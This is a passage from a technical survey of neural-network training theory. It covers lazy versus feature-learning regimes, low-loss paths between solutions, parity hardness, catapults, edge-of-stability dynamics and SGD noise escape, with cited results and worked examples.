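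These measurements are weak evidence about the infinite limit. Dividing the total change by the square root of the width gives a typical change per unit of 0.049 in the narrower network and 0.061 in the wider one, but this should vanish in the limit. A total change of constant size would also become a negligible fraction of the layer's activity as the layer widened. St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that many tiny changes can affect the output, but this is far from replacing one set of features with another.

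### Scalings that let features change

With the 1/m scaling, each unit has to change more during training, so even an infinitely wide network can learn features. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on a task whose correct answers came from a network with three hidden units. As they widened the trained network, its test error became high with the 1/√m scaling but stayed close to zero with the 1/m scaling.

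Another of their experiments shows that lazy training can miss a better solution. A network with 50 hidden units could reproduce the three-unit network exactly. With the same training method, it did well from small random weights but settled at a higher loss from large ones, apparently in a local minimum near its start.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify the possible scalings more generally. They let each layer's multiplier, the size of its random starting weights and the step size vary as powers of the width. Some choices make the network's activity grow without bound, and others leave its output unchanged during training. They prove that, in the limit of infinite width, every other choice leads either to changing features or to training with a fixed kernel, but not both. The result covers training runs whose number of steps doesn't grow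 with the width.

With the usual initialisation, the step size has to shrink as the network gets wider to keep training stable, so the kernel stays fixed in the limit of infinite width. Yang and Hu note that ordinary networks of finite width do learn features. They also propose a scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, that lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable. When they used it to learn numerical representations of words, American cities and states separated into two groups, whereas with the fixed kernel their arrangement was essentially random.

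Gradient descent can also provably learn useful features that the network lacked at its starting point. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022), Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi consider inputs with d random Gaussian coordinates and a target that is a polynomial of degree p in only r directions of the input. A fixed-kernel method needs about dᵖ examples to learn such a target, because it can't adapt its features to those directions. Damian and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs only about d²r + drᵖ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, that is 21,600 examples instead of 100 million.

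Their method removes the constant and linear parts of the target, then takes one very large step on the first layer. They set the weight decay to one divided by the step size, so this step cancels the random starting weights and leaves only a multiple of the gradient. The gradient points mainly along the r directions that matter, because the target curves only in those. They then draw new random offsets for the hidden units and train only the output weights.

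The proof requires the target's average curvature to reveal all r directions the target depends on. Without this condition, according to the paper, any gradient-based learner would need about d^(p/2) examples to learn some targets that depend on a single direction. The training method is also unusual because it takes only one gradient step on the first layer. But it is still gradient descent, and the final features barely depend on the random initial weights.

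### Which regime do practical networks occupy?

Chizat and colleagues tested the lazy regime on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the outputs of two standard image classifiers by ten million. After training, every ReLU was active on the same inputs as before, which strongly suggests that the networks were behaving like their linearisations.

| Network, widened | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
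|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The gap is large, but fixed features may not explain all of it. The lazy networks reached only 61 and 55 per cent on their own training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to slopes that made the linearised problem very slow to solve. A different method with fixed random features reached 84.2 per cent. The experiment shows that lazy training does not explain these classifiers' accuracy, but it doesn't isolate what feature learning adds.

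Researchers now commonly describe practical networks as feature learners. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says they often operate far from the lazy limit, and *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says real networks are in the feature-learning regime. These statements summarise a general view rather than report measurements, and there seem to be no published measurements that settle whether it holds for large language model pretraining.

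A network can also change regimes during training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports the tangent kernel of a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, during 800 passes through its training data. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 passes, and from about pass 219 its pattern looked the same until the end. This suggests that the model learned features early and then trained almost lazily with them. However, the kernel covered only ten training images, so it could fail to reflect changes that affected other inputs.

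Training can also move a network away from its starting point. Weight decay does this even in the linear example. Each step multiplies 2θ₁ − θ₂ by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay coefficient, so this quantity gradually shrinks from 6 towards 0. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the run first approaches (3.4, 0.8), then drifts over several thousand steps almost to (1, 2), the solution it could not reach without decay.

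Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, analyse what weight decay does to a network that starts with a nearly fixed kernel. Their theory covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^D for some fixed D. Weight decay stops such a network from fitting its targets exactly. For a component of the target that the kernel represents with strength Λ, the fraction left unfitted is

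Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where λ is the suitably normalised decay setting. If Dλ is 0.01, a component with strength 1 keeps about 1 per cent of its error, but a component with strength 0.01 keeps half. The remaining error is therefore proportionally largest where the current features are weakest. It continues to produce gradients, which can strengthen those features.

Pracher and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition with thousands of combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ. After the networks had fitted their training data, the kernel kept developing the patterns the task needs. The delay before the networks generalised was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), as the theory predicts. The direct measurements of the kernel are better evidence of changing features than the match with the theory. The timing alone is not evidence of such change, since the linear example drifts on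 the same timescale with fixed features, and the theory assumes, without deriving it, that the remaining error strengthens the useful features.

Noise can have a similar effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that adding random errors to the training labels gradually shrinks the first layer's weights until every hidden unit leaves the lazy regime.

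### Starting from features the network has already learned

Lazy training from random weights can't explain why a network would get stuck with features it learned early, because a network trained this way never learns new features.

The theorems don't require random starting weights, so we can also apply them to learned features by letting θ₀ be the weights of a pretrained network that we train further. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's region has radius 4E/α, so if the network already does well on the new data, E is small and the weights can't move far before the error is gone. If the Jacobian also stays nearly constant there, the network fits the new data with its old features. This may be common in practice, as Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to their linearisations during fine-tuning.

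How readily a pretrained network changes its features can depend on choices made before pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study a simple model that multiplies each input coordinate by a hidden weight and then by an output weight. After pretraining, they reset the output weights and train the model on a new task. When many solutions fit the new data, gradient descent converges to the one that minimises a penalty determined by the scale of the original weights.

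At one extreme the penalty is the sum of βᵢ²/|bᵢ|, where bᵢ is the coefficient that pretraining gave to coordinate i and βᵢ is the new one. The penalty for using a coordinate is therefore smaller when its pretrained coefficient was larger. At another extreme the penalty is the sum of |βᵢ|, which ignores pretraining and favours solutions that use few coordinates. Starting pretraining with a first layer that is small relative to the second moves the penalty towards the sum of |βᵢ|. Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting gives both the full preference for pretrained coordinates and the full preference for using few coordinates.

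They tested the idea on an image classifier pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two more. Shrinking the starting weights of its earlier layers improved its accuracy on the new classes, though not consistently across settings. After fine-tuning, the final layer used fewer dimensions, mostly ones it had already used after pretraining, so fine-tuning seems to have selected from old features more than it rebuilt them.

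Networks that are free to change their features can also forget more of what they learned earlier. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied a single scale setting to move image classifiers between the two regimes, and trained them on parts of CIFAR-10 one after another. The networks whose features changed more, as measured by CKA, forgot more of the earlier parts.

Gradient descent provably preserves a network's starting features when the network's scale, the step size and the remaining error keep its slopes nearly constant. Damian and colleagues proved that this doesn't hold for gradient descent in general. However, the features their network discarded were random and supported no existing ability, so the proof doesn't cover replacing features that do.

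## Is there a downhill route to a different set of features, and can gradient descent find it?

Gradient descent can rebuild the features behind a working ability only if there is a path through weight space to different features along which the loss never rises much. Even if such a path exists, gradient descent may not follow it.

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines what it means for a downhill path to be missing. For a given loss level c, the settings of the weights with loss at or below c may form several separate regions, with no continuous path between them that stays at or below c. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss the network can reach, and a spurious valley is a region that contains no global minimum. A network in a spurious valley must climb above c to reach a global minimum. If there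 are no spurious valleys, every setting of the weights has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

Sutherland's one-weight network shows why this may not be enough. Gradient descent gets stuck at w = −1, yet the weight could move from there along the flat stretch to 0 and then down to the solution at 1, so there is no spurious valley.

The definition also leaves out the case that matters most for rebuilding, which is a network that fits its data perfectly. Such a network is at a global minimum, however badly organised its features are. To reorganise them without losing accuracy, it must follow a path from one global minimum to another.

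### Building new features beside the old ones

In a two-layer network, such a path is easy to construct if some hidden units are spare. Suppose that two numbers describe each image, x₁ for the background and x₂ for the shape, and that the network's output is

v₁ReLU(w₁·x) + v₂ReLU(w₂·x)

Every training image has x = (1, 1) and a target of 1. At the start w₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = 1, so the first unit detects the background and does all the work. The second unit is spare, because v₂ = 0. Three changes replace the background detector with a shape detector:

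1. Move w₂ to (0, 1), so that the second unit detects the shape. The output stays the same because v₂ is zero.
2. Gradually change the output weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). After a fraction t of this change they are (1 − t, t), and the output on a training image is (1 − t) + t = 1.
3. Set w₁ to zero. This removes the background detector, which no longer affects the output.

The training loss stays at zero throughout, but the output for an image with the background and no shape, x = (1, 0), changes from 1 to 0. The network has rebuilt its ability using the shape instead of the background.

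The same construction works with many units and imperfect fits. During the second step, the output is a blend of what the old and new units produce, (1 − t)f_old + t·f_new. The usual losses, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss used for classification, are convex in the output, which means that

L((1 − t)f_old + t·f_new) ≤ (1 − t)L(f_old) + tL(f_new)

The loss therefore never exceeds the higher of its two end values. If the old features give a loss of 0.02 and the new ones 0.01, the loss halfway is at most 0.015.

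This weakens one part of the argument from learning order, the claim that a network would have to reconcile the mechanisms it had learned separately. A unified mechanism can instead form in spare units and then replace both, if the network has room for a complete replacement. Do and colleagues' skull network still worked after they pruned most of its weights, which suggests that large networks may often have that room.

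Even if every unit is in use, it may be possible to free some. A unit's activity on the N training examples forms a list of N numbers. If this list is a weighted sum of other units' lists, those units can take over its contribution without changing any training output, which frees the unit. With more than N units, at least one can always be freed this way, because at most N lists of N numbers can be linearly independent. If N units have independent lists, the output weights alone can fit any targets. Venturi and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that a two-layer network with at least N hidden units has no spurious valleys, for any continuous activation function and any convex loss.

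### How wide must the network be?

Later theorems cover deeper networks and paths between global minima. In *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), Quynh Nguyen proved that 2N units in the first hidden layer are enough for all the settings below any given loss to form one connected region. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced this to N + 1. Both results require later layers to narrow towards the output. They also require an activation function such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, so they don't cover the ordinary ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

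*When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli, 2021) needs far fewer units because it connects only certain pairs of solutions. Its theorem requires widths proportional to √N in the last two hidden layers. It also requires that a subset of the last hidden layer's units can fit the data almost as well as the whole layer, once new output weights are chosen.

The table applies these theorems to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

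| Theorem | Sufficient width | Width for CIFAR-10 | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venturi and colleagues | N, in a two-layer network | 50,000 | No spurious valleys |
| *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* | 2N, in the first hidden layer | 100,000 | One connected region at every loss level |
| Nguyen | N + 1, in the first hidden layer | 50,001 | One connected region at every loss level |
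| Nguyen and colleagues | Proportional to √N, in the last two hidden layers | About 2,900 each | A low-loss path between suitable solutions |

The last figure is for ten classes and two layers of equal width. It is much larger than √50,000 (about 224) because the exact condition includes constants and the number of classes.

Most real networks are far narrower than the first three theorems require. One experiment in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses networks with 32 filters per layer on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A filter is not quite the same as a single unit, because it acts at many positions in an image, but the gap between 32 and 60,000 is still enormous. Language models have thousands or tens of thousands of units per layer and train on trillions of word fragments.

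These widths are sufficient, but a narrower network may also have the paths it needs. Extra width doesn't guarantee those paths for all data, however. Venturi and colleagues prove that for a two-layer ReLU network of any width, some data distribution produces an arbitrarily deep spurious valley. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for any width there is a dataset, generated by a network with two hidden units, for which some global minima are disconnected from others.

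Both results rely on data chosen to be difficult. For more ordinary data, Venturi and colleagues show that a wide network with random starting weights probably has a path to a low loss along which the loss never rises. However, the path changes only the output weights, so their result doesn't show that the network can improve its features.

Disconnected solutions don't necessarily have different features either. In the smallest case of Nguyen's proof that N units can be too few, a network with two hidden units and two outputs has to fit two examples whose targets are not multiples of each other. It can do so only if the 2-by-2 table of hidden activity has a non-zero determinant. Swapping the two units swaps the table's columns, which reverses the determinant's sign. Any continuous path between the two arrangements must therefore pass through a point where the determinant is zero and no output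 weights fit both examples, so the two networks are disconnected even though they have the same features.

Bad minima also occur on simple data. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) generated targets by adding up k ReLU units with perpendicular input weights, then trained networks of the same form on random Gaussian inputs. They gave a computer-assisted proof that, for every k from 6 to 20, a trained network that also has k units has local minima where the loss is above zero.

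Gradient descent often ended up in these minima. Safran and Shamir ran it 1,000 times at each size, and the share of runs that got trapped rose from 0.3 per cent with 6 units to 34.6 per cent with 10 and 94 per cent with 20. Training a few more units than the target had made this much less common. For an 18-unit target, 90 per cent of runs got trapped with 18 trained units, 36.9 per cent with 19 and none with 20.

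The minimum Safran and Shamir found for six units looks like a small case of fracture. Five trained units each closely matched one target unit but also responded weakly to the direction of the sixth. The sixth trained unit pointed largely away from that direction. The network therefore handled one target feature in five separate pieces, and no small change to its weights could lower the loss. But Safran and Shamir kept every output weight at 1, so the network couldn't adjust those weights to shift work between units.

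### Curved paths between trained networks

Experiments suggest that real networks have more low-loss paths than the theorems guarantee. Garipov and colleagues reported in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) that curves of nearly constant accuracy connect separately trained image classifiers, even when the loss is high along the straight line between them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes more generally that "the solutions that we are finding in practice are all connected together".

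The early evidence for this was weaker than it looked. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) found a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script that limited the method to solutions already close together. They also ran another early method, AutoNEB, four times on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The highest training loss on its paths ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network and 2.3 for an untrained one.

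Tian and colleagues developed a more reliable method. It moves one layer of the first network slightly towards the corresponding layer of the second, rescales the layer's weights to restore their original spread, and trains briefly to bring the loss back down. It repeats these steps until the two layers match, and generally works through the layers from input to output. Between separately trained ResNet18 classifiers, the training loss on the path never exceeded 0.006. The method also worked on several newer kinds of image classifier, including a compact transformer.

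This is good evidence that curved paths are common between image classifiers. But the method is given the second network's weights as an endpoint, which ordinary training doesn't have. The two networks may also have similar features in different units, so a path between them doesn't necessarily involve rebuilding features.

Spare capacity helps to explain why the paths exist. Kuditipudi and colleagues call a network dropout stable if one can remove at least half the units in each layer and rescale the rest with little effect on the loss. They prove that a low-loss path joins any two such networks, and their proof uses the same moves as the two-layer construction. Their small MNIST networks were fairly dropout stable even though they were trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training.

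This explanation doesn't cover every case. Nguyen and colleagues found that moderately sized networks, and networks trained on harder data such as CIFAR-10, were often not dropout stable. Removing units and retraining the remaining subnetworks still produced low-loss paths. A network may therefore have spare capacity that becomes usable only after its remaining units adjust.

### Why gradient descent does not follow the path unaided

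The gradients of the two-layer network show why it doesn't carry out the construction by itself. Let e be the error on an example, the output minus the target. With the loss ½e², averaged over the examples, the gradients for unit i are

- for its output weight vᵢ, the average of e·σ(wᵢ·x)
- for its input weights wᵢ, the average of e·vᵢ·σ′(wᵢ·x)·x

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. If vᵢ is zero, the second gradient is zero whatever the error. A spare unit therefore receives no signal to develop a new feature, and the first step of the construction doesn't happen.

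This obstacle is usually temporary. If some error remains and the spare unit's activity correlates with it, the first gradient step moves vᵢ away from zero, and the input weights can then start to change.

A perfect fit is more serious, because e is then zero on every example and both gradients vanish for every unit. In the background and shape example, gradient descent leaves the output weights unchanged, even if the second unit already detects the shape. Random minibatches don't help, because each minibatch gradient is also zero. The cross-entropy loss still has a slope, but a very small one. If a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 99.9 per cent, the slope of the loss with respect to that answer's score is only 0.001 in size.

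Something therefore has to keep pushing on the weights after the network fits its data. This pressure can come from remaining error, a regulariser such as weight decay, added noise or new data. It also influences which features the network ends up with.

Weight decay illustrates this in the same example. It shrinks the background detector's weights until the output falls slightly below 1, say to 0.99. The resulting error raises the output weight of every unit that is active on the training images, including the spare shape detector. If the penalty is c/2 times the sum of the squared weights, training can settle only when each active unit satisfies

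c·wᵢ = −e·vᵢ·x

Since x = (1, 1), each active unit ends up giving the background and the shape equal weight. The network used to rely entirely on the background and now relies on both. An image with the background and no shape gets an output of about 0.5. Both features fit the training data equally well, and weight decay favours using both.

New data can supply that reason. Suppose we add an image with the background and no shape, x = (1, 0), and a target of 0. The old network outputs 1 for this image, so gradient descent reduces the background detector's output weight. This also lowers the output on the original images, and gradient descent raises the shape detector's output weight to correct the new error. The total loss falls even though the outputs for the original images get slightly worse at first.

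### Finding the right features late in training

In *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, Zhou and Ge (2024) prove that weight decay can help gradient descent find the right features late in training. They study a student network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a smaller two-layer ReLU network, the teacher, on Gaussian inputs.

Training starts with one large gradient step, which leaves at least one student unit pointing in nearly the same direction as each teacher unit. The next stage fits the output weights while keeping those directions fixed. Finally, gradient descent trains both layers with weight decay, halving the decay coefficient each time the weights converge. As the error approaches zero, every student unit either lines up exactly with a teacher unit or vanishes.

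The final stage improves on what early feature learning can achieve alone. The first layer of Damian and colleagues' network is fixed after one step, so the network has to approximate the target with many random features in roughly the right directions, and it needs more units to reach a lower error. In Zhou and Ge's method, the number of units needed depends only on the teacher, because the features keep improving.

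The proof shows that gradient descent can rebuild features in a limited sense, by making approximate features exact and removing unnecessary units. But the final stage begins with a low loss and a student unit already near every teacher direction, so the proof doesn't show that gradient descent can abandon a working but badly organised set of features for a very different one. Several student units can also end up copying the same teacher unit.

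The theorem also requires the teacher units to point in clearly different directions and the target to meet much the same curvature condition as in Damian and colleagues' proof. Zhou and Ge trained only the output weights in the middle stage because proving convergence when both layers train together in that stage remains an open problem. The guaranteed time is also long. The largest step size the proof allows shrinks with the twelfth power of the decay coefficient, so halving the coefficient divides that limit by 4,096.

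### When gradients contain little information about the target

The gradient of the remaining error doesn't always point towards better features. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) demonstrates this with parities. Each input is a list of d zeros and ones, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. The network has to learn which of the 2^d possible subsets determines the labels.

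Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the correct label. For the squared loss, the gradient averaged over all inputs is

E[p∇p] − E[h∇p]

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A fixed function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions, because its squared correlations with them add up to at most its own average square. So if the average squared length of ∇p is at most G², the squared difference that the hidden subset makes to the gradient, averaged over all possible subsets, is at most G²/2^d.

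For d = 30, the typical difference is at most G/32,768, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. This holds for any architecture, so making the network larger without changing G doesn't help.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is enough to represent any parity. Accuracy improved more slowly as d grew, and at around d = 30 it stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train. They saw no sign that bad local minima caused the failure.

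Rewarding intermediate steps can make such problems much easier. In another experiment, each input was a set of k images of lines that sloped up or down, and the label depended on whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Networks that also received the correct slope for each image learned much faster than networks that received only the label. For larger k, the networks given only the label made no progress even after 20,000 training steps, while 2,500 steps were enough for the others to make progress.

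Sometimes the target itself contains useful intermediate steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with leap complexity. For inputs made of +1s and −1s, they write the target as a sum of products of input coordinates. They then arrange the products in the order that keeps the largest number of new coordinates introduced at once as small as possible. That number is the leap. For example:

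- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 1, because each product adds one new coordinate.
- z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 4, because all four coordinates arrive together.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. With d = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first target takes about 100 steps and the second about a million. They prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks on a class of targets with Gaussian inputs, using a modified form of SGD.

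The difference comes from the size of the initial signal. For the product of four coordinates, the gradient's correlation with the relevant coordinates starts at about d^(−3/2), or 0.001 when d = 100. In the first target, z₁ alone gives a strong signal. Once the network has learned z₁, the product z₁z₂ gives a strong signal for z₂, and so on.

Early features can therefore help a network find later ones. This complicates the argument from learning order, which treats early features mainly as an obstacle. But the early features here are correct parts of the final answer, so the network adds to them without replacing them. If a better mechanism depends on many coordinates at once and has no useful intermediate steps, gradient descent may take far too long to find it.

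These limits depend on how training starts and how it uses the data. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that SGD can imitate any learning algorithm whose running time and number of examples grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, if it starts from a suitable network. This network is built so that SGD carries out the algorithm's steps, but it doesn't depend on the particular function to be learned.

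Such a network can learn parities when SGD uses one example at a time. Averaging the gradient over all inputs removes nearly all information about the hidden subset, but a gradient from one example can reveal that example's label. Slightly more than d labelled examples are usually enough to work out the subset by solving a system of equations. Abbe and Sandon also prove that if the gradients contain a modest amount of noise, gradient descent on the full data can't learn parities efficiently, whatever network it starts from.

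Their result rules out a general proof that SGD can never reorganise what a network has learned, because a suitable starting network could make SGD carry out an algorithm that does so. But ordinary networks start from random weights, and the proof gives no reason to think they would behave this way.

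## How do large steps and gradient noise move a network out of a solution?

Gradient descent can leave a solution even when the loss rises in every direction around it. Large steps can overshoot a narrow valley, and random variation in minibatch gradients can push the weights uphill. Either effect might let a network move away from the features it learned first.

### Steps that are too long for the valley

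Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, the loss is about ½cx², where x is the displacement from the lowest point. The slope is cx, so one step replaces x by

x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

The displacement shrinks only if the factor 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature c to be below 2/η. With a step size η of 0.05, the limit is 40. In a valley of curvature 5, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.75, so the weights settle. In a valley of curvature 50, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands on the opposite side of the minimum, 1.5 times as far from it as before. Ten such steps turn a displacement of 0.01 into 0.58.

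The network that multiplies its input by w and then by v has both sharp and flat valleys. With the loss (vw − 1)², the sharpness at a perfect fit is 2(v² + w²), which is 5 at v = √2, w = 1/√2 and about 50 at v = 5, w = 0.2. If gradient descent starts beside the sharper solution, at v = 5 and w = 0.21, with a step size of 0.05, the loss is initially 0.0025. But w swings back and forth across the valley in growing steps, and after 12 steps the loss is almost 17. Six steps later it is below 0.001. The weights settle at about v = 3.57 and w = 0.28, where the sharpness is about 26.

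Large steps carried this network over a region where the loss was thousands of times higher than at the start. But the solution it reached computes the same function as the one it left, using the same single feature at a slightly different scale.

*The Large Learning Rate Phase of Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper, named this the catapult effect. In its simplified model of a very wide network, small steps give lazy training, larger steps give a catapult followed by convergence, and still larger steps make training diverge. For ReLU networks, the largest workable step size was often about six times the stability limit at the start of training. Large steps alone can therefore move a wide network out of the lazy regime.

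Very small steps could not have made the move in the example. In the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, v² − w² never changes, so the run would have kept it at about 25. A quantity that gradient flow keeps constant whatever the training data is called a conservation law. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) gives the known laws for two-layer ReLU networks, which, without biases, say that each hidden unit keeps the value of

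vᵢ² − ‖wᵢ‖²

where wᵢ are its input weights and vᵢ is its output weight. If a unit starts with vᵢ = 2 and ‖wᵢ‖ = 1, this value is 3, so vᵢ can never reach zero, and a unit that raises the output can't become one that lowers it. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that the commonly reported laws leave no other independent ones to find in the cases it covers, though *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) calls finding all the laws of a given network highly challenging. They limit gradient flow more than practical training, because finite steps and weight decay both break them. The catapult in the example cut v² − w² from about 25 to 12.7.

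### The edge of stability

A network can also start in a gentle valley and reach the limit later, because sharpness tends to rise during training. This rise, called progressive sharpening, still has no theoretical explanation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tracked it in a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, using all the data at every step. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights began to swing along the most sharply curved direction, and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below 200 and the swings died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed close to 200, and the loss fell over the long run but not at every step. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

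The two-weight network helps explain why the sharpness falls back. Each step lowers v by 0.1 × e × w, where e is the error vw − 1. When w is too large, e is positive and v falls. When w is too small, e is negative and v rises, but by less, because the change in v is proportional to w. The swings in w therefore reduce v on average, which lowers the sharpness because v accounts for nearly all of it.

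Cohen and colleagues give a general version of this argument, building on earlier work by Damian, Nichani and Lee. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from a central point θ̄, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

g(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is its gradient. The middle term makes the weights swing, and it averages out because x keeps changing sign. The last term doesn't average out, since x² is never negative. Each step therefore includes a small downhill step on the sharpness itself, which grows with the square of the swing. In a 2026 talk, *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen concluded that gradient descent converges "because it keeps the curvature small".

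The same analysis suggests that the edge of stability is less disruptive than it looks. Averaging out the swings gives a smooth path that follows the gradient of the loss, minus the part that would push the sharpness above the limit. Cohen and colleagues found that this path closely predicted where gradient descent went over long periods on a range of networks. The loss falls steadily along the path, so the temporary rises come from the swings around it. At the edge of stability, gradient descent therefore seems to steer around sharp regions more than it jumps between distant solutions.

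### Do these moves change features?

Only the scale of the feature changed in the two-weight network, but more can change in larger networks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, trained a five-layer network on 128 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 6, above the stability limit of 3.6. They split the loss according to the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel, which are patterns of error across the training examples that a lazy network would correct independently of one another. The spike in the loss came from the five patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The rest of the loss kept falling almost uninterrupted, so the catapult left most of what the network had learned intact.

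Zhu and colleagues also measured which input directions most affected a network's output, and compared them with those of the function that generated the labels. On a synthetic task, the match rose from 0.81 with full-batch training to 0.95 with minibatches of five examples, and the test loss fell from 0.74 to 0.42. Small minibatches produce more catapults, and they propose that this explains the improvement. But smaller minibatches also add noise between catapults, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the catapults. Better evidence comes from full-batch training, where raising the step size triggered several catapults without minibatch noise and also improved test performance.

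Step size can determine whether a feature appears at all. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) analyses simplified two-layer networks that need a unit with a non-zero offset, so that it responds only above some threshold. Gradient descent fails to learn that unit when the step size is below a critical value. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which longer periods of training with large steps led to sparser representations.

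These studies compare whole training runs, so they don't show what large steps do to a network that has already learned something. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, come closer to showing this. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge of stability, then made two copies and halved the step size for one. The copy that kept the larger steps was faster to learn mislabelled images and images the researchers had altered to lie far from their class average. It was slower to learn typical images and ambiguous ones.

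The two copies had the same weights and data when they separated, so this is strong evidence that step size affects what a network learns next. But Kwag and colleagues tracked the loss on groups of images, which can't show whether either copy had replaced the features behind an ability it already had. None of these experiments shows whether such a replacement happened.

### Escape by minibatch noise

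Minibatch noise keeps the weights moving even where the average gradient is zero. It also leads SGD to settle in flatter places than full-batch training does. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network with a step size of 0.01, for which the stability limit is 200. The sharpness settled at about 202 with full-batch training and about 131 with minibatches of 50. They extend the account above by proposing that noise adds to the swings along the sharpest direction, and that larger swings reduce the sharpness more strongly.

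Noise might also carry the weights over a hill in the loss and into another valley. The simplest model treats the weights as a particle that receives random kicks of constant average strength. The typical time to escape is then roughly proportional to

exp(ΔL/D)

where ΔL is the height of the loss barrier and D is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. If ΔL/D is 5, halving the step size or doubling the batch size raises it to 10 and makes the wait about 150 times as long. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) reports this exponential dependence on batch size in small experiments. Once the barrier is large compared with the noise, SGD can stay trapped for extremely long times, as *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out.

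With a squared loss, real minibatch noise shrinks as the network fits its data better, and it disappears at a perfect fit. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) conclude that the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the bottom of the valley. Suppose the loss at the bottom is 0.01 and the loss at the top rises from 0.1 to 1. The barrier's height grows elevenfold, but the logarithm of the ratio only doubles. By the same formula, a well-fitted solution is harder to leave, because lowering the loss at the bottom also raises the ratio.

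Rare, very large jumps caused by gradient noise also change how a network escapes a solution. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) compares several models of noise, which differ sharply in how much the loss barrier around a solution affects escape.

| Model of the noise | What the escape time depends on |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | Exponentially on the height of the barrier |
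| Strength that varies with the weights | On a power of the barrier's height |
| Occasional very large jumps | On the width of the valley, and not on the barrier's height |

Noise can also fail to move the weights where there is no barrier. This matters for rebuilding because the zero-loss path from a background detector to a shape detector is flat. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, an online study, simulated SGD on simple landscapes with one or two weights. In these models, the noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature, so it vanishes along flat directions. On one landscape, the runs reached a line of perfect solutions and stopped there, although moving along it would not have raised the loss.

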